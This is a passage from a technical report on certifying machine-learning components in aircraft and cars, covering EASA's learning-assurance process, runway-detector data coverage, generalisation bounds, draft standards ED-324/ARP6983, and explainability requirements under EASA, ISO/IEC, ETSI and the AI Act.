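EASA draws the process as a W, which is two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers collect data, train a model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify the result. They use conventional methods to set the requirements at the top left of the W and to test the finished component against them at the top right. The rest of the aircraft is developed in an ordinary V in parallel.

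At the top left, the team also refines the whole system's operating conditions into an ODD for the learned component. "Daylight and good visibility" is enough for a pilot's manual, but someone collecting training images needs ranges for the sun's angle, the camera's contrast and the blur from vibration. These ranges can depend on each other. On a normal three-degree descent, an aircraft 3 kilometres from touchdown is about 157 metres up, so the ODD need not include a height of 20 metres at that distance. EASA wants both people who know the aircraft system and people who know the learned component to review the parameters and ranges.

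The team derives data quality requirements from the ODD. These requirements, the closest thing in the process to a design specification, specify how accurate, detailed and representative the data must be, how the team will label the data, and how anyone can trace an image back to its origin.

Next the team collects, labels and prepares the images. Preparation can introduce risks. Suppose the team shrinks each image to 512 pixels across to speed up training. With a 60-degree lens, a runway 30 metres wide and 5 kilometres away then covers about three pixels. The image size is a derived requirement, meaning one that arose during development and does not trace back to a request from the aircraft's designers. EASA wants developers to report such requirements to the engineers who carry out the safety assessment, who may decide that three pixels are too few.

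The team divides the images into three separate sets. It uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to compare versions and choose one. It keeps the test set aside until it has chosen. EASA warns that if the team goes on to improve the data or the training because of a poor test result, it may need a new test set, since it has used the old one to make decisions.

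For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. This requirement is weak for video, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart count as different data points, but a network that has memorised one will do well on the other. A team building a runway detector would do better to keep all its images of a given airport in the same set.

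Before training, the team writes down the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting values and the performance it expects. It must also analyse whether training is stable, meaning that a few wrong labels or a different random start do not produce a noticeably different model. This only partly addresses Salay and colleagues' concern that retraining can arbitrarily rearrange a network's internal structure, because two models can perform alike and still work differently inside.

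The team then verifies the trained model by measuring its performance on the test set, checking each requirement, and testing it with small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and under adverse conditions. These conditions include snow and fog, scenes outside the ODD, and "adversarial" inputs constructed to mislead the network.

The second V is needed because the model that runs on the aircraft differs slightly from the one the team has just tested. Engineers remove the parts needed only for training, convert the file format and often simplify the arithmetic so that the model fits the aircraft's hardware. A parameter of 0.7364 might become 94/128, or about 0.7344. One such change has little effect, but a network may contain millions of them. EASA therefore asks engineers to set tolerances in advance and rerun the test set on the converted version, which it calls the inference model. Engineers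 must address any change that may affect the model's behaviour, such as pruning some of its connections, in the first V. Existing aviation guidance covers most of the remaining software work, but EASA says graphics processors need new hardware guidance, partly because their timing can be hard to predict.

Before conventional testing resumes, EASA asks for a step called "verification of verification". The team confirms that the test set covered the whole ODD, that the tests covered every requirement, and that they measured performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. These checks replace structural coverage, which is uninformative for a network. The team also keeps the data sets under version control, like source code, so that an accident investigator could recover the exact images used to develop a given model.

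### Looking for gaps in the runway data

EASA expects industry standards to guide the choice of ODD parameters. For a landing aid like Daedalean's, an illustrative list might look like this:

| ODD parameter | Range | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 5 km | Images from every distance band, with the aircraft's position recorded accurately enough to calculate the right answer |
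| Height of the sun | At least 5° above the horizon | Flights from early morning to evening, with exact times |
| Direction of the sun relative to the camera | Any | Approaches towards the sun as well as away from it |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | Haze as well as clear air, with a weather record for each flight |
| Runway surface | Asphalt or concrete, wet or dry | All four combinations |
| Surroundings | Fields, town, water, desert or snow | Several airports of each kind, so that every data set has its own |

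One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and count the images in each. Suppose the team uses ten distance bands, six for the sun's height, eight for its direction and four for visibility, along with the four surfaces and five surroundings. That makes 10 × 6 × 8 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 38,400 cells. Half a million images would average about 13 per cell, but in practice they would be spread unevenly, because test flights tend to take place in good weather near the company's base.

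Suppose that no image shows a wet runway with a low sun straight ahead, when glare off the surface could hide the markings. Counting one parameter at a time will miss the gap, because the team has plenty of images of wet runways, of low sun and of approaches towards the sun. Checking pairs may also miss it, because all three pairs are covered if the team has images of wet runways with a low sun behind the aircraft, wet runways with a high sun ahead, and dry runways with a low sun ahead. Covering every pair is feasible because there are only 556 pairs of values, compared with 38,400 cells, but it can leave three-way gaps. The full count shows this gap as a block of 400 empty cells. The team can then fly more approaches, add synthetic images or remove that combination from the ODD.

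However, the full count soon becomes impractical. Ten more yes-or-no parameters would raise the number of cells to 39 million, nearly all of them empty. The count also shows gaps only in the parameters that the team listed. Some runways, for example, have a displaced threshold, where the landing area begins well beyond the start of the pavement. If the list omits this feature and none of the team's airports has it, every cell can be full and the network may still guide aircraft to the wrong spot. The test set will not reveal the mistake, because the team collected it using the same list. Under ISO 21448, this would be an insufficiency of specification in an unknown scenario.

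EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. It points to methods that work on the images themselves, such as a function that estimates whether a set of images comes from the expected distribution. The function needs no labels, so it is easy to test, and it might flag displaced thresholds if they appeared in a new batch of images. But it cannot detect that they are missing from the images used to define the expected distribution.

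To find more concrete methods, EASA managed a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. According to the concept paper, the project found that teams have to assess data completeness case by case, using several tools and usually extensive expert judgement. For the runway detector, noticing that the data lacks displaced thresholds depends on having a reviewer who has landed on a runway that has one.

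### Why generalisation bounds are usually too loose

Even with no gaps in the data, the team needs some reason to believe that the error rate it measured in development will hold in flight. Objective LM-04 asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds. If E_in is the model's error rate on its training data and E_out is its error rate in operation, the generalisation gap is

G = |E_out − E_in|

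A bound has the form P(G < ε) > 1 − δ, where G is the gap between the error rate in flight and the error rate in training. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, for example, that gap would be less than one percentage point for more than 999 in 1,000 of the training sets the team might have drawn.

The classic bounds go back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. EASA gives this version:

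G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the size of the largest set of examples that the model can label in every possible way, using different parameters for each labelling. A very flexible model could have fitted wrong labels as well as correct ones, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that it will do well on new data.

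With δ = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| VC dimension | Training images | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1 million | 1 million | 83 percentage points |
| 1 million | 10 million | 55 percentage points |
| 1 million | 100 million | 23 percentage points |
| 1 million | 124 billion | 1 percentage point |

A VC dimension of a million is modest for a neural network, since it is usually at least the number of parameters. If such a network were trained to detect runways on ten million images and had a training error rate of 2 per cent, the bound would still allow an error rate of up to 57 per cent in flight. A camera taking 30 frames a second would need about 131 years to collect 124 billion images, and neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate examples.

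Real networks usually generalise much better than this bound guarantees. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model of that type and every possible distribution of inputs. EASA says that for large models such bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it allows for tighter ones. Compressing the model is one way to get a tighter bound.

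For now, EASA allows applicants to obtain bounds from a test set instead. Because the model is fixed before it is tested on these images, the bound does not depend on the model's flexibility. Under Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent test images are enough to bound the error rate in flight to within about 2 percentage points of the measured rate, with the same 99.9 per cent confidence. A million images narrow this to 0.2 points. The drawback is that the team needs a large test set that it cannot also use for training.

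Both kinds of bound assume that the images are independent draws from the same mix of conditions that the aircraft will meet. If the data omit runways with displaced thresholds, the result will be wrong, with no sign of the error in the calculation. The bounds also apply only to average error, so a detector with a 2 per cent error rate might still fail on every wet runway with the sun ahead. The result of LM-04 depends on the data requirements, so it cannot make up for weak ones.

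### The limits EASA sets

Objectives like LM-04 are one reason EASA's 2024 concept paper covers only the first two of its three levels of AI authority. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who takes every decision and action. At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions itself while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all.

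EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. With supervised learning, where the training data include the right answers, it will initially accept no components at development assurance level (DAL) A or B, the levels for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. With unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will accept only DAL D. EASA explains that there is little operational experience with its guidance so far, and that there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels.

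Restricting the landing aid to daylight and good visibility helps, because the pilot can see the runway and notice bad guidance. If the same network guided an automatic landing in fog, it would almost certainly fall into one of the excluded levels. In conventional designs, developers can sometimes give an item a lower level because an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned component.

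The third limit is that the model must be frozen when EASA approves it. The applicant has to confirm that the system cannot learn in service. The paper also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An airline's landing aid could not adapt to the airports it visits most, even if that would improve it, because the evidence from the W-shaped process would not apply to the changed model.

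The remaining applications mostly inform or warn pilots. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to be systems that alert the crew when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

### From guidance to proposed rules

The concept paper is only guidance. EASA took its first step towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the NPA as a new set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The NPA sets out a general framework for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is to connect this framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation.

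The proposal keeps most of the 2024 limits. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system can be and does not allow systems to learn during operation. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The data requirements are also familiar, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations must define the operational domain, show that the training, validation and test data represent it, keep the data sets independent and make the data traceable. They must also monitor the system in service for changes in performance.

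Pilots have objected to including Level 2. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that it would caution against any framework that might grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA responds that a person keeps full oversight and can always override the system. The Uber operator in Tempe also had full oversight in principle, but was watching a television show. EASA seems aware of the problem, since it wrote in its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Better training data would not solve this problem, because it is one of human factors.

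Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

The guidance has moved ahead of the proposed rules. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 AI and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge rather than patterns in data. According to mefby, it also cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, at low levels of criticality.

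The most contentious change may be what mefby reports as the "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. This would relax the strict position of 2024. There is a fair argument for the change, since a landing aid that prevents many accidents and causes a few may save lives, and demanding more evidence than anyone can produce would keep it out of use. But the argument is somewhat circular, because the applicant would need good evidence of performance to be allowed to supply less evidence. According to mefby, the draft addresses this by letting systems collect real-world data in "shadow operations". That could solve the problem if the data came from enough flights.

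### The joint standard and the US approach

EASA's objectives mostly state what a developer should achieve, and the agency expects industry standards to supply much of the detail on how. The main candidate is a joint document from the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe, which calls it ED-324, and SAE International in the United States, which calls it ARP6983. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. Like EASA, the committee draws a boundary around the learned model and the data processing it needs, and treats everything inside as one unit for assurance. Existing standards still apply outside the boundary.

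SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to US officials, shows where the draft's scope differs from that of EASA's 2024 paper. Air traffic systems have their own integrity scales, AL and SWAL, on which lower numbers are stricter.

| | EASA concept paper, 2024 | ED-324/ARP6983, draft of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft components | DAL C or lower | DAL C or lower |
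| Air traffic systems | AL 4 or SWAL 3, or less strict | AL 3 or SWAL 2, or less strict |
| Unsupervised learning | Only at DAL D, AL 5 or SWAL 4 | Not covered |
| Learning in service | Not accepted | Not covered |
| Human factors and information security | Covered | Not covered |

For ground systems, the draft standard thus goes one assurance level beyond EASA's limit. A supplier of air traffic software could follow it completely at SWAL 2, and EASA would still not accept the application. For aircraft, the upper limit is the same in both, but a company that followed only the standard would still have to address EASA's objectives on human factors, security and ethics separately.

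The committee also states in its presentation that a deployed model is software, that it is "either correct and qualified" or neither, and that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at agreed thresholds. This implies that a correct model can make mistakes. A landing aid that misses one runway in 200 is correct if its requirement allows one in 100. Braband and Schäbe wanted to count such errors as random failures, whereas the committee writes them into the requirement and reserves random failure for the hardware. This is tidier, but it makes safety depend heavily on whoever chooses the threshold and on whether the missed runways have something in common.

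Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside comments until mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June, but EUROCAE's annual report, published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). Later editions are to cover more techniques. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, sets a June 2027 target for analysing what reinforcement learning would require.

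The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from the same difficulty. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes systems that gain their abilities "by learning rather than design", without the engineering principles that normally guide a design. It distinguishes learned AI, which is frozen, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. These positions are close to EASA's, but the roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and contains nothing like EASA's numbered objectives for data, training and verification.

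The FAA has also pursued research. In 2022 it published a study of Daedalean's landing aid, which EASA drew on for the example in the concept paper. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work between 2021 and 2024 held in the US transport department's library, evaluated current verification methods and described continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The FAA intends to rely on industry standards where it can. The delay to ARP6983 therefore probably matters more in the United States than in Europe, where applicants can use EASA's list to prepare.

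## What standards ask for under interpretability and explainability

Under learning assurance, an assessor checks the data, the training and the test results, but nobody has to understand how the network tells a runway from a taxiway. EASA concedes in its 2024 concept paper that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough, so it adds a separate group of objectives on explainability. Other standards bodies and EU legislators have written requirements on the same subject, sometimes calling it interpretability or transparency.

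The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" do not reliably indicate what a document requires. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, that the terms have different and sometimes conflicting meanings among authors, groups and fields.

### Three words and their definitions

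Interpretability, in the sense used so far, is a property of the model. Explainability is a system's ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results. Transparency concerns disclosure.

TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification on explainability published in September 2025, defines explainability as the property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Transparency means that appropriate information about the system, such as its limitations and data sources, reaches its stakeholders. The word "appropriate" matters because disclosing some details can compromise security or privacy. The document does not distinguish explainability from interpretability, and it notes that some circles use "interpretability" for what it calls explainability. But it has a narrower term, "intrinsic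 interpretability", for a model whose structure or content shows its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. Access to the structure is not enough to meet this definition, and a note adds that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.

The emergency brake shows that a system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the manufacturer publishes the pedestrian detector's parameters, training images and test results. The detector is then transparent but not interpretable, since nobody can tell from a million numbers why it missed the kneeling mechanic. Suppose instead that a supplier replaces the network with a dozen secret rules about an object's height, width and speed. The supplier's engineers can interpret the detector, but it is not transparent to anyone else, and if the car simply brakes, the driver gets no explanation. If the manufacturer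 keeps the original network and adds a screen that shows the camera picture with a box around the detected person, the driver learns what the car braked for. The system then has some explainability, although the network is no easier to interpret.

A display that explains a network's decision may be correct and still misrepresent what the network did. ISO/IEC distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not it played any part. Either one counts as an explanation when expressed in a form people can understand. The message "braking for a person on the crossing" would be a sound justification even if the network had reacted to the painted stripes and would have braked on an empty crossing. TS 6254 allows an explanation for an end user to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to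 the system's inner workings. That is reasonable for its example of a loan applicant, who mostly wants to know what to change, but dangerous in safety evidence, because a plausible justification can hide the defect an assessor is looking for.

EASA divides explainability by audience. "Development and post-ops" explainability makes the model understandable to engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Operational explainability gives end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, understandable information on how the system reached its results. In ISO/PAS 8800, explainability is one of several safety-related properties of an AI system. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, uses "explicability" as a synonym for explainability in its technical specification TS 104 224, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing*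 (2025), and sums it up as "show your working". It defines transparency as being open to inspection with nothing hidden.

ISO/IEC and EASA also define "post hoc" differently. For ISO/IEC, a post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training and can cover a single output or the whole model. EASA uses "post hoc" only for explanations of a single output and calls explanations of the whole model "a priori". Finding the images that most strongly activate a trained network is therefore a post hoc method for ISO/IEC and an a priori method for EASA.

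### Four forms of requirement

This table sorts the requirements into four types by what somebody has to do. The documents seldom specify what would be enough to meet them, so the last column is partly a suggestion.

| What the developer must do | Who needs it | When | What could count as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model simple enough to inspect | Designers and assessors | When the team chooses a type of model | An assessor applies the model's rules by hand to new cases and gets the same outputs |
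| Produce explanations as development evidence | Designers, assessors and the certification authority | Before approval, and again after retraining | Documented analyses, with a response to every defect they reveal |
| Inform the operator | Pilots, drivers, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers | In training and during use | Trials in which operators catch more of the system's mistakes, in time to act |
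| Record enough to reconstruct an accident | Investigators, the manufacturer and the operating company | The system records during use, and people analyse the data later | An engineer rebuilds the sequence of inputs and outputs from the recorder alone |

The first form is the strictest and the rarest. ISO/IEC calls the test in the table "simulatability", meaning people's ability to apply a model's criteria mentally and obtain its output. TS 6254 lists inherently interpretable components as one of four technical approaches, along with post hoc methods, designs that produce explanations with their results, and empirical analysis. Empirical analysis includes studying a model's errors and removing parts of it to see what changes, so a team that counts how often its detector misses kneeling people is using an explainability method in this sense. EASA's objectives, ETSI's specification and the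 AI Act do not require a simple model.

Developers of simple components sometimes claim an advantage in explainability. *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams* (2026) describes a check on event cameras, sensors that report changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The check computes a correlation between −1 and +1 for each region of the view and raises an alarm when the value falls too low. The paper claims that this meets the explainability requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 "by construction", because anyone can follow the formula. But the low value alone does not show whether the cause is a faulty pixel, which needs repair, or an unexpected obstacle, which is an emergency for the driver. The formula also does a much easier job than the pedestrian detector, which has to recognise people.

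The fourth form requires no insight into a model. The NTSB could reconstruct the Uber crash second by second because the driving system had logged its labels and predictions. The investigators would also have needed the second form to find out why the perception software classified a person with a bicycle as a vehicle.

### EASA's objectives for developers and investigators

EASA words each explainability objective as something the applicant should do. For some, it adds an "anticipated means of compliance", its current idea of what would satisfy the objective. The numbers and wording below come from the 2024 concept paper, the latest issue EASA has finalised. Halldale lists explainability among the subjects of NPA 2025-07, so the final rules may differ. The development objectives apply at all AI levels, and EASA expects criticality to be the main factor in how far it relaxes them.

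Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed expertise. For Daedalean's landing aid, the list would include the engineers who train the network, the certification authority and accident investigators.

EXP-02 calls for a description of what each of them needs. EASA expects explanations to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the model, and supporting the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. A certification specialist might ask whether the network recognises runways by their edges and markings, or by the perimeter road beside them in most training images. The first goal is the closest thing in the paper to the traceability that engineers lose when a network replaces code.

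EXP-03 asks the applicant to identify and document explanation methods that satisfy those needs. They can work on the model as a whole or on single outputs. For image networks, the examples of the first kind include pictures of what the network's filters respond to and the inputs that activate a given part of it most strongly. The second kind includes saliency maps, which colour the pixels that influenced a result, and local approximation, in which a simple model imitates the network's behaviour around one image. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects research to change it. The objective comes with no test of whether a method tells the truth about the network, which is the hard part. (Researchers have found ways to check, with mixed results.)

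Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on actual measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. If the landing aid reports 1,000 runways at 90 per cent confidence, about 900 of them should be runways. The objective sets no limit on how far the real figure may stray from 900. A confidence value also doesn't explain the result. For example, a network that finds perimeter roads instead of runways could report 90 per cent confidence and be right nine times out of ten on the images in its test set.

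The next three objectives are about monitoring. Under EXP-05, the system should be able to check that its inputs stay within the ODD, both in range and in distribution. A sun 3° above the horizon would be out of range for the landing aid. A winter in which nearly every approach has the sun at 6° would be within range but unlike the mix of conditions in the training data. Under EXP-06, the system should also be able to check that its outputs stay within specified performance limits, and under EXP-07, that confidence stays at the specified level. EASA reasons that the outputs may not always be fully reliable, so users should get the confidence value as part of an explanation where they need it.

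EXP-08 adds the results of the three monitors to the data the applicant records. The last, EXP-09, calls for a means of recording and retrieving the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the end user.

Only EXP-01 to EXP-03 therefore call for insight into the model. A manufacturer could meet the other six, which make up most of EASA's explainability objectives for developers, without anyone understanding how its network finds a runway. Those six may still do more for safety than the first three, since a monitor, unlike a saliency map in a certification file, can warn a pilot in flight.

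EASA's recording objective is the most detailed of the nine and covers three uses of the data. The organisation that operates the system uses them to monitor the safety of its operations. The applicant uses them to see how the system performs in service, such as whether the inputs are drifting away from the ODD. Investigators use them after an accident. Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue as long as it operates. For accidents, the data should be sufficient to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, identify when communication between the system and the user broke down, and reveal unexpected behaviour. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps data for long periods without power for accident investigation, but not for ordinary monitoring.

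A complete record of the inputs is especially valuable for a frozen model, because investigators can run the same images through the same network, obtain the same outputs, and apply whatever explanation methods exist by then. The size of such a record makes it hard to keep. A camera that takes 30 colour pictures a second at 512 by 512 pixels produces about 85 gigabytes an hour before compression, and compression that discards detail could change the network's answer. ETSI warns that a detailed record of every decision could overload a fast system, and asks designers to specify which events they log. A log that starts only when the landing aid raises an alarm would be of little help after an accident in which the aid gave a wrong answer with high confidence and raised no alarm.

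EASA also specifies which objectives an applicant must revisit when something changes. If a company wants to use an approved model at a new airport, it can keep the lists of people and needs from EXP-01 and EXP-02, but it must revisit EXP-03 through EXP-09. If it only moves the model to a different onboard computer, it doesn't have to revisit EXP-03 either. The objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording still apply, presumably because they depend on the equipment as well as the network.

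None of these objectives replaces the data and test requirements. EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. Explanations of a poorly performing network are mostly useful for repairing it.

### What the pilot should learn, and when

A second set of objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concerns the end user, and its relevance depends on what the AI does. At Level 1A, where a system might only highlight other aircraft on a display, EASA asks for nothing beyond existing rules on cockpit design. From Level 1B upwards, the user needs explanations to judge the system's proposals or cooperate with it. A typical Level 1B system recommends an airport for a diversion. At Level 3B, however, the system is fully autonomous and has no end user who needs operational explanations, although developers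 and investigators still need explanations of their own.

Under EXP-10, the applicant should determine what explanation is needed for each output that bears on the user's task. Five attributes describe a good explanation.

*Understandability* (EXP-11) means that the explanation is clear and unambiguous. The user should perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it.

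*Relevance* (EXP-12) has the most useful definition of the five. An explanation is relevant if its recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation could include the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the training, the factors considered and their weights, the trade-offs made, and the sources of the data. The diversion assistant could tell the crew that it ranked one airport first because of fuel, and that the airport's weather report is forty minutes old. The report's age may be the most valuable item, because the pilot can check it. The landing aid could draw its runway outline over the camera picture. A pilot who saw the outline on a taxiway would reject the guidance without knowing anything about the network.

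*Level of abstraction* (EXP-13 and EXP-14) is the amount of detail in an explanation. It should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system, and users should be able to adjust it if the system allows customisation. Too much detail takes time to absorb, and too little leaves the user guessing. EASA observes that users who trust the system may accept less detail and those with low trust may ask for more. This is probably true, but it is risky to use as a design rule. The Uber operator in Tempe trusted the car enough to watch television, and a system that gave such a person less information would make the problem worse. EASA's 2026 conference paper itself lists over-trust among the difficulties of AI.

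*Timeliness* (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when the explanation appears and whether the user can ask for more. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will handle differently. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come afterwards. This applies to the emergency brake, because a driver cannot usefully read an explanation in the last 1.5 seconds. The user then has to rely on "latent" explainability, the knowledge of the system they gained beforehand. Pilots can gain it through airline training on each system, but many drivers never read the manual.

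For *validity* (EXP-17), EASA states only that the applicant should ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid, and it adds no means of compliance. "Valid" could mean true of the world or true of the model. The explanation "runway identified by its threshold markings" is true of the world if the markings are there, but it is false of the model if the network relied on the perimeter road. The distinction between justification and rationale would help here, and an applicant would be wise to settle with the agency which of the two it has to show.

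EXP-18 and EXP-19 also concern monitoring. The user's training should include procedures for when a monitor reports unfamiliar inputs or low confidence, and the system should warn of unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act. EASA notes that such a warning will not raise trust in the system, which is appropriate if explanations are meant to let people judge a system correctly.

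### Mandatory words and missing pass marks

EASA's paper is guidance throughout, and TS 6254 describes methods and advises on choosing them. The other documents contain firmer language, though not always about explanations:

| Document | Mandatory | Advisory or conditional | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, for companies that claim conformity | Safety analysis of the causes of AI errors | Deriving safety requirements from properties such as explainability | Each project sets its own |
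| ETSI TS 104 224, for companies that claim conformity | Documents on purpose, data sources and liability, a list of logged events, and a stated accuracy | Methods for judging data quality | The designer states the figure |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for high-risk systems | Output that users can interpret, and effective human oversight | A description of the system's ability to explain its output | None |

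Explainability can become a requirement under ISO/PAS 8800 in two ways. The less binding way is through the document's list of safety properties, which includes explainability. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the document recommends that developers derive AI safety requirements from several inputs, including these properties, the definition of the input space and insufficiencies found in operation. A team can therefore decide whether its pedestrian detector needs an explainability requirement.

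The harder route is the required safety analysis of what causes AI errors. Priyadershi and colleagues looked for demands of this kind in four publications and graded them as hard, soft or missing. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 lists two techniques suited to this analysis. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Counterfactual analysis examines what would have changed the result, such as whether the detector would have detected the mechanic standing up.

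How much this requires a team to explain its network is debatable, because safety standards describe outcomes and leave the methods open. Priyadershi and colleagues say they had to use judgement to turn the clauses into tests for explanation methods, and they concede that other readings would favour no particular method. One such reading is that controlled experiments are enough. If a team photographs the same mechanic standing and kneeling, in the same light and beside the same van, and the detector misses only the kneeling figure, the team has found a cause without examining the network's internals, but it has not learned which other postures the detector will miss.

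ETSI's specification has more mandatory wording than any other standard in this comparison, but much of it concerns documentation. The system documentation "shall" identify the purpose of the system, the origin and role of each data source, and the party liable for correcting errors. A layperson should be able to follow the main data flows. In one example, a garden camera recognises cats, dogs, foxes and badgers, and an owner who knows its purpose can test it by walking a dog past. Methods for determining data quality are only "strongly recommended", which is surprising compared with learning assurance, where much of the argument depends on data quality. The specification describes explanation methods such as saliency maps but sets no requirements for them.

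The ETSI specification requires designers to publish the accuracy they expect. They should give it as precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the system detects. ETSI's example is a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats. The system reports eight dogs, but three of them are cats, so precision is 5/8 (62.5 per cent) and recall is 5/12 (42 per cent). The specification does not rule out a recall of 42 per cent, so a pedestrian detector that missed seven people out of twelve could comply if its documentation gave the figure.

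Article 13 of the AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the people or organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's technical capability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The provider of a detector with no such capability could argue that this requirement does not apply, but would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output.

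Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. To the extent "appropriate and proportionate", they must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account.

Both articles are about interpreting the output rather than the model. A box around the detected pedestrian might partly meet them, while a fully interpretable model with a confusing display might not. Neither article specifies how to measure "sufficiently" or "correctly".

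Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, EU regulators have to take the articles' requirements into account when they write each sector's own rules, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains them. According to the agency's 2026 conference paper, EASA wants a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context". Until EASA publishes a more exact standard, applicants will have to propose a level themselves and persuade the agency that it is enough.

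## Whether explanation methods can supply the evidence

EASA's objective EXP-03 leaves the applicant to choose explanation methods, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to decide how to find the causes of AI errors. Researchers have developed dozens of explanation methods, mostly for debugging models or reassuring their users. A safety team that uses one of these methods may get the wrong kind of explanation. For example, a list of important inputs does not describe the chain of events that led to a crash. The explanation may also be of the right kind but false.

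### What each method returns

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs. The most popular version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among the members of a team. Suppose a simple detector uses an object's height and movement to estimate a 90 per cent probability that it is a pedestrian. The estimate would be 10 per cent with neither input, 50 per cent with height alone and 30 per cent with movement alone. Height adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 50 points. Movement gets 30. Real models have too many inputs for anyone to try every order, so software estimates the averages and returns them as a ranked list.

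A saliency map does something similar for pictures. The simplest method is to slide a plain rectangle across the image and record how far the network's confidence drops at each position. Cima and colleagues illustrate this with an aircraft detector. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Grad-CAM applies the gradient to one of the network's later layers and produces a coarser map. These maps can be useful. One revealed that a classifier trained to tell huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background, an example that Cima and colleagues repeat.

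A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that produces a different output, preferably with as small a change as possible.

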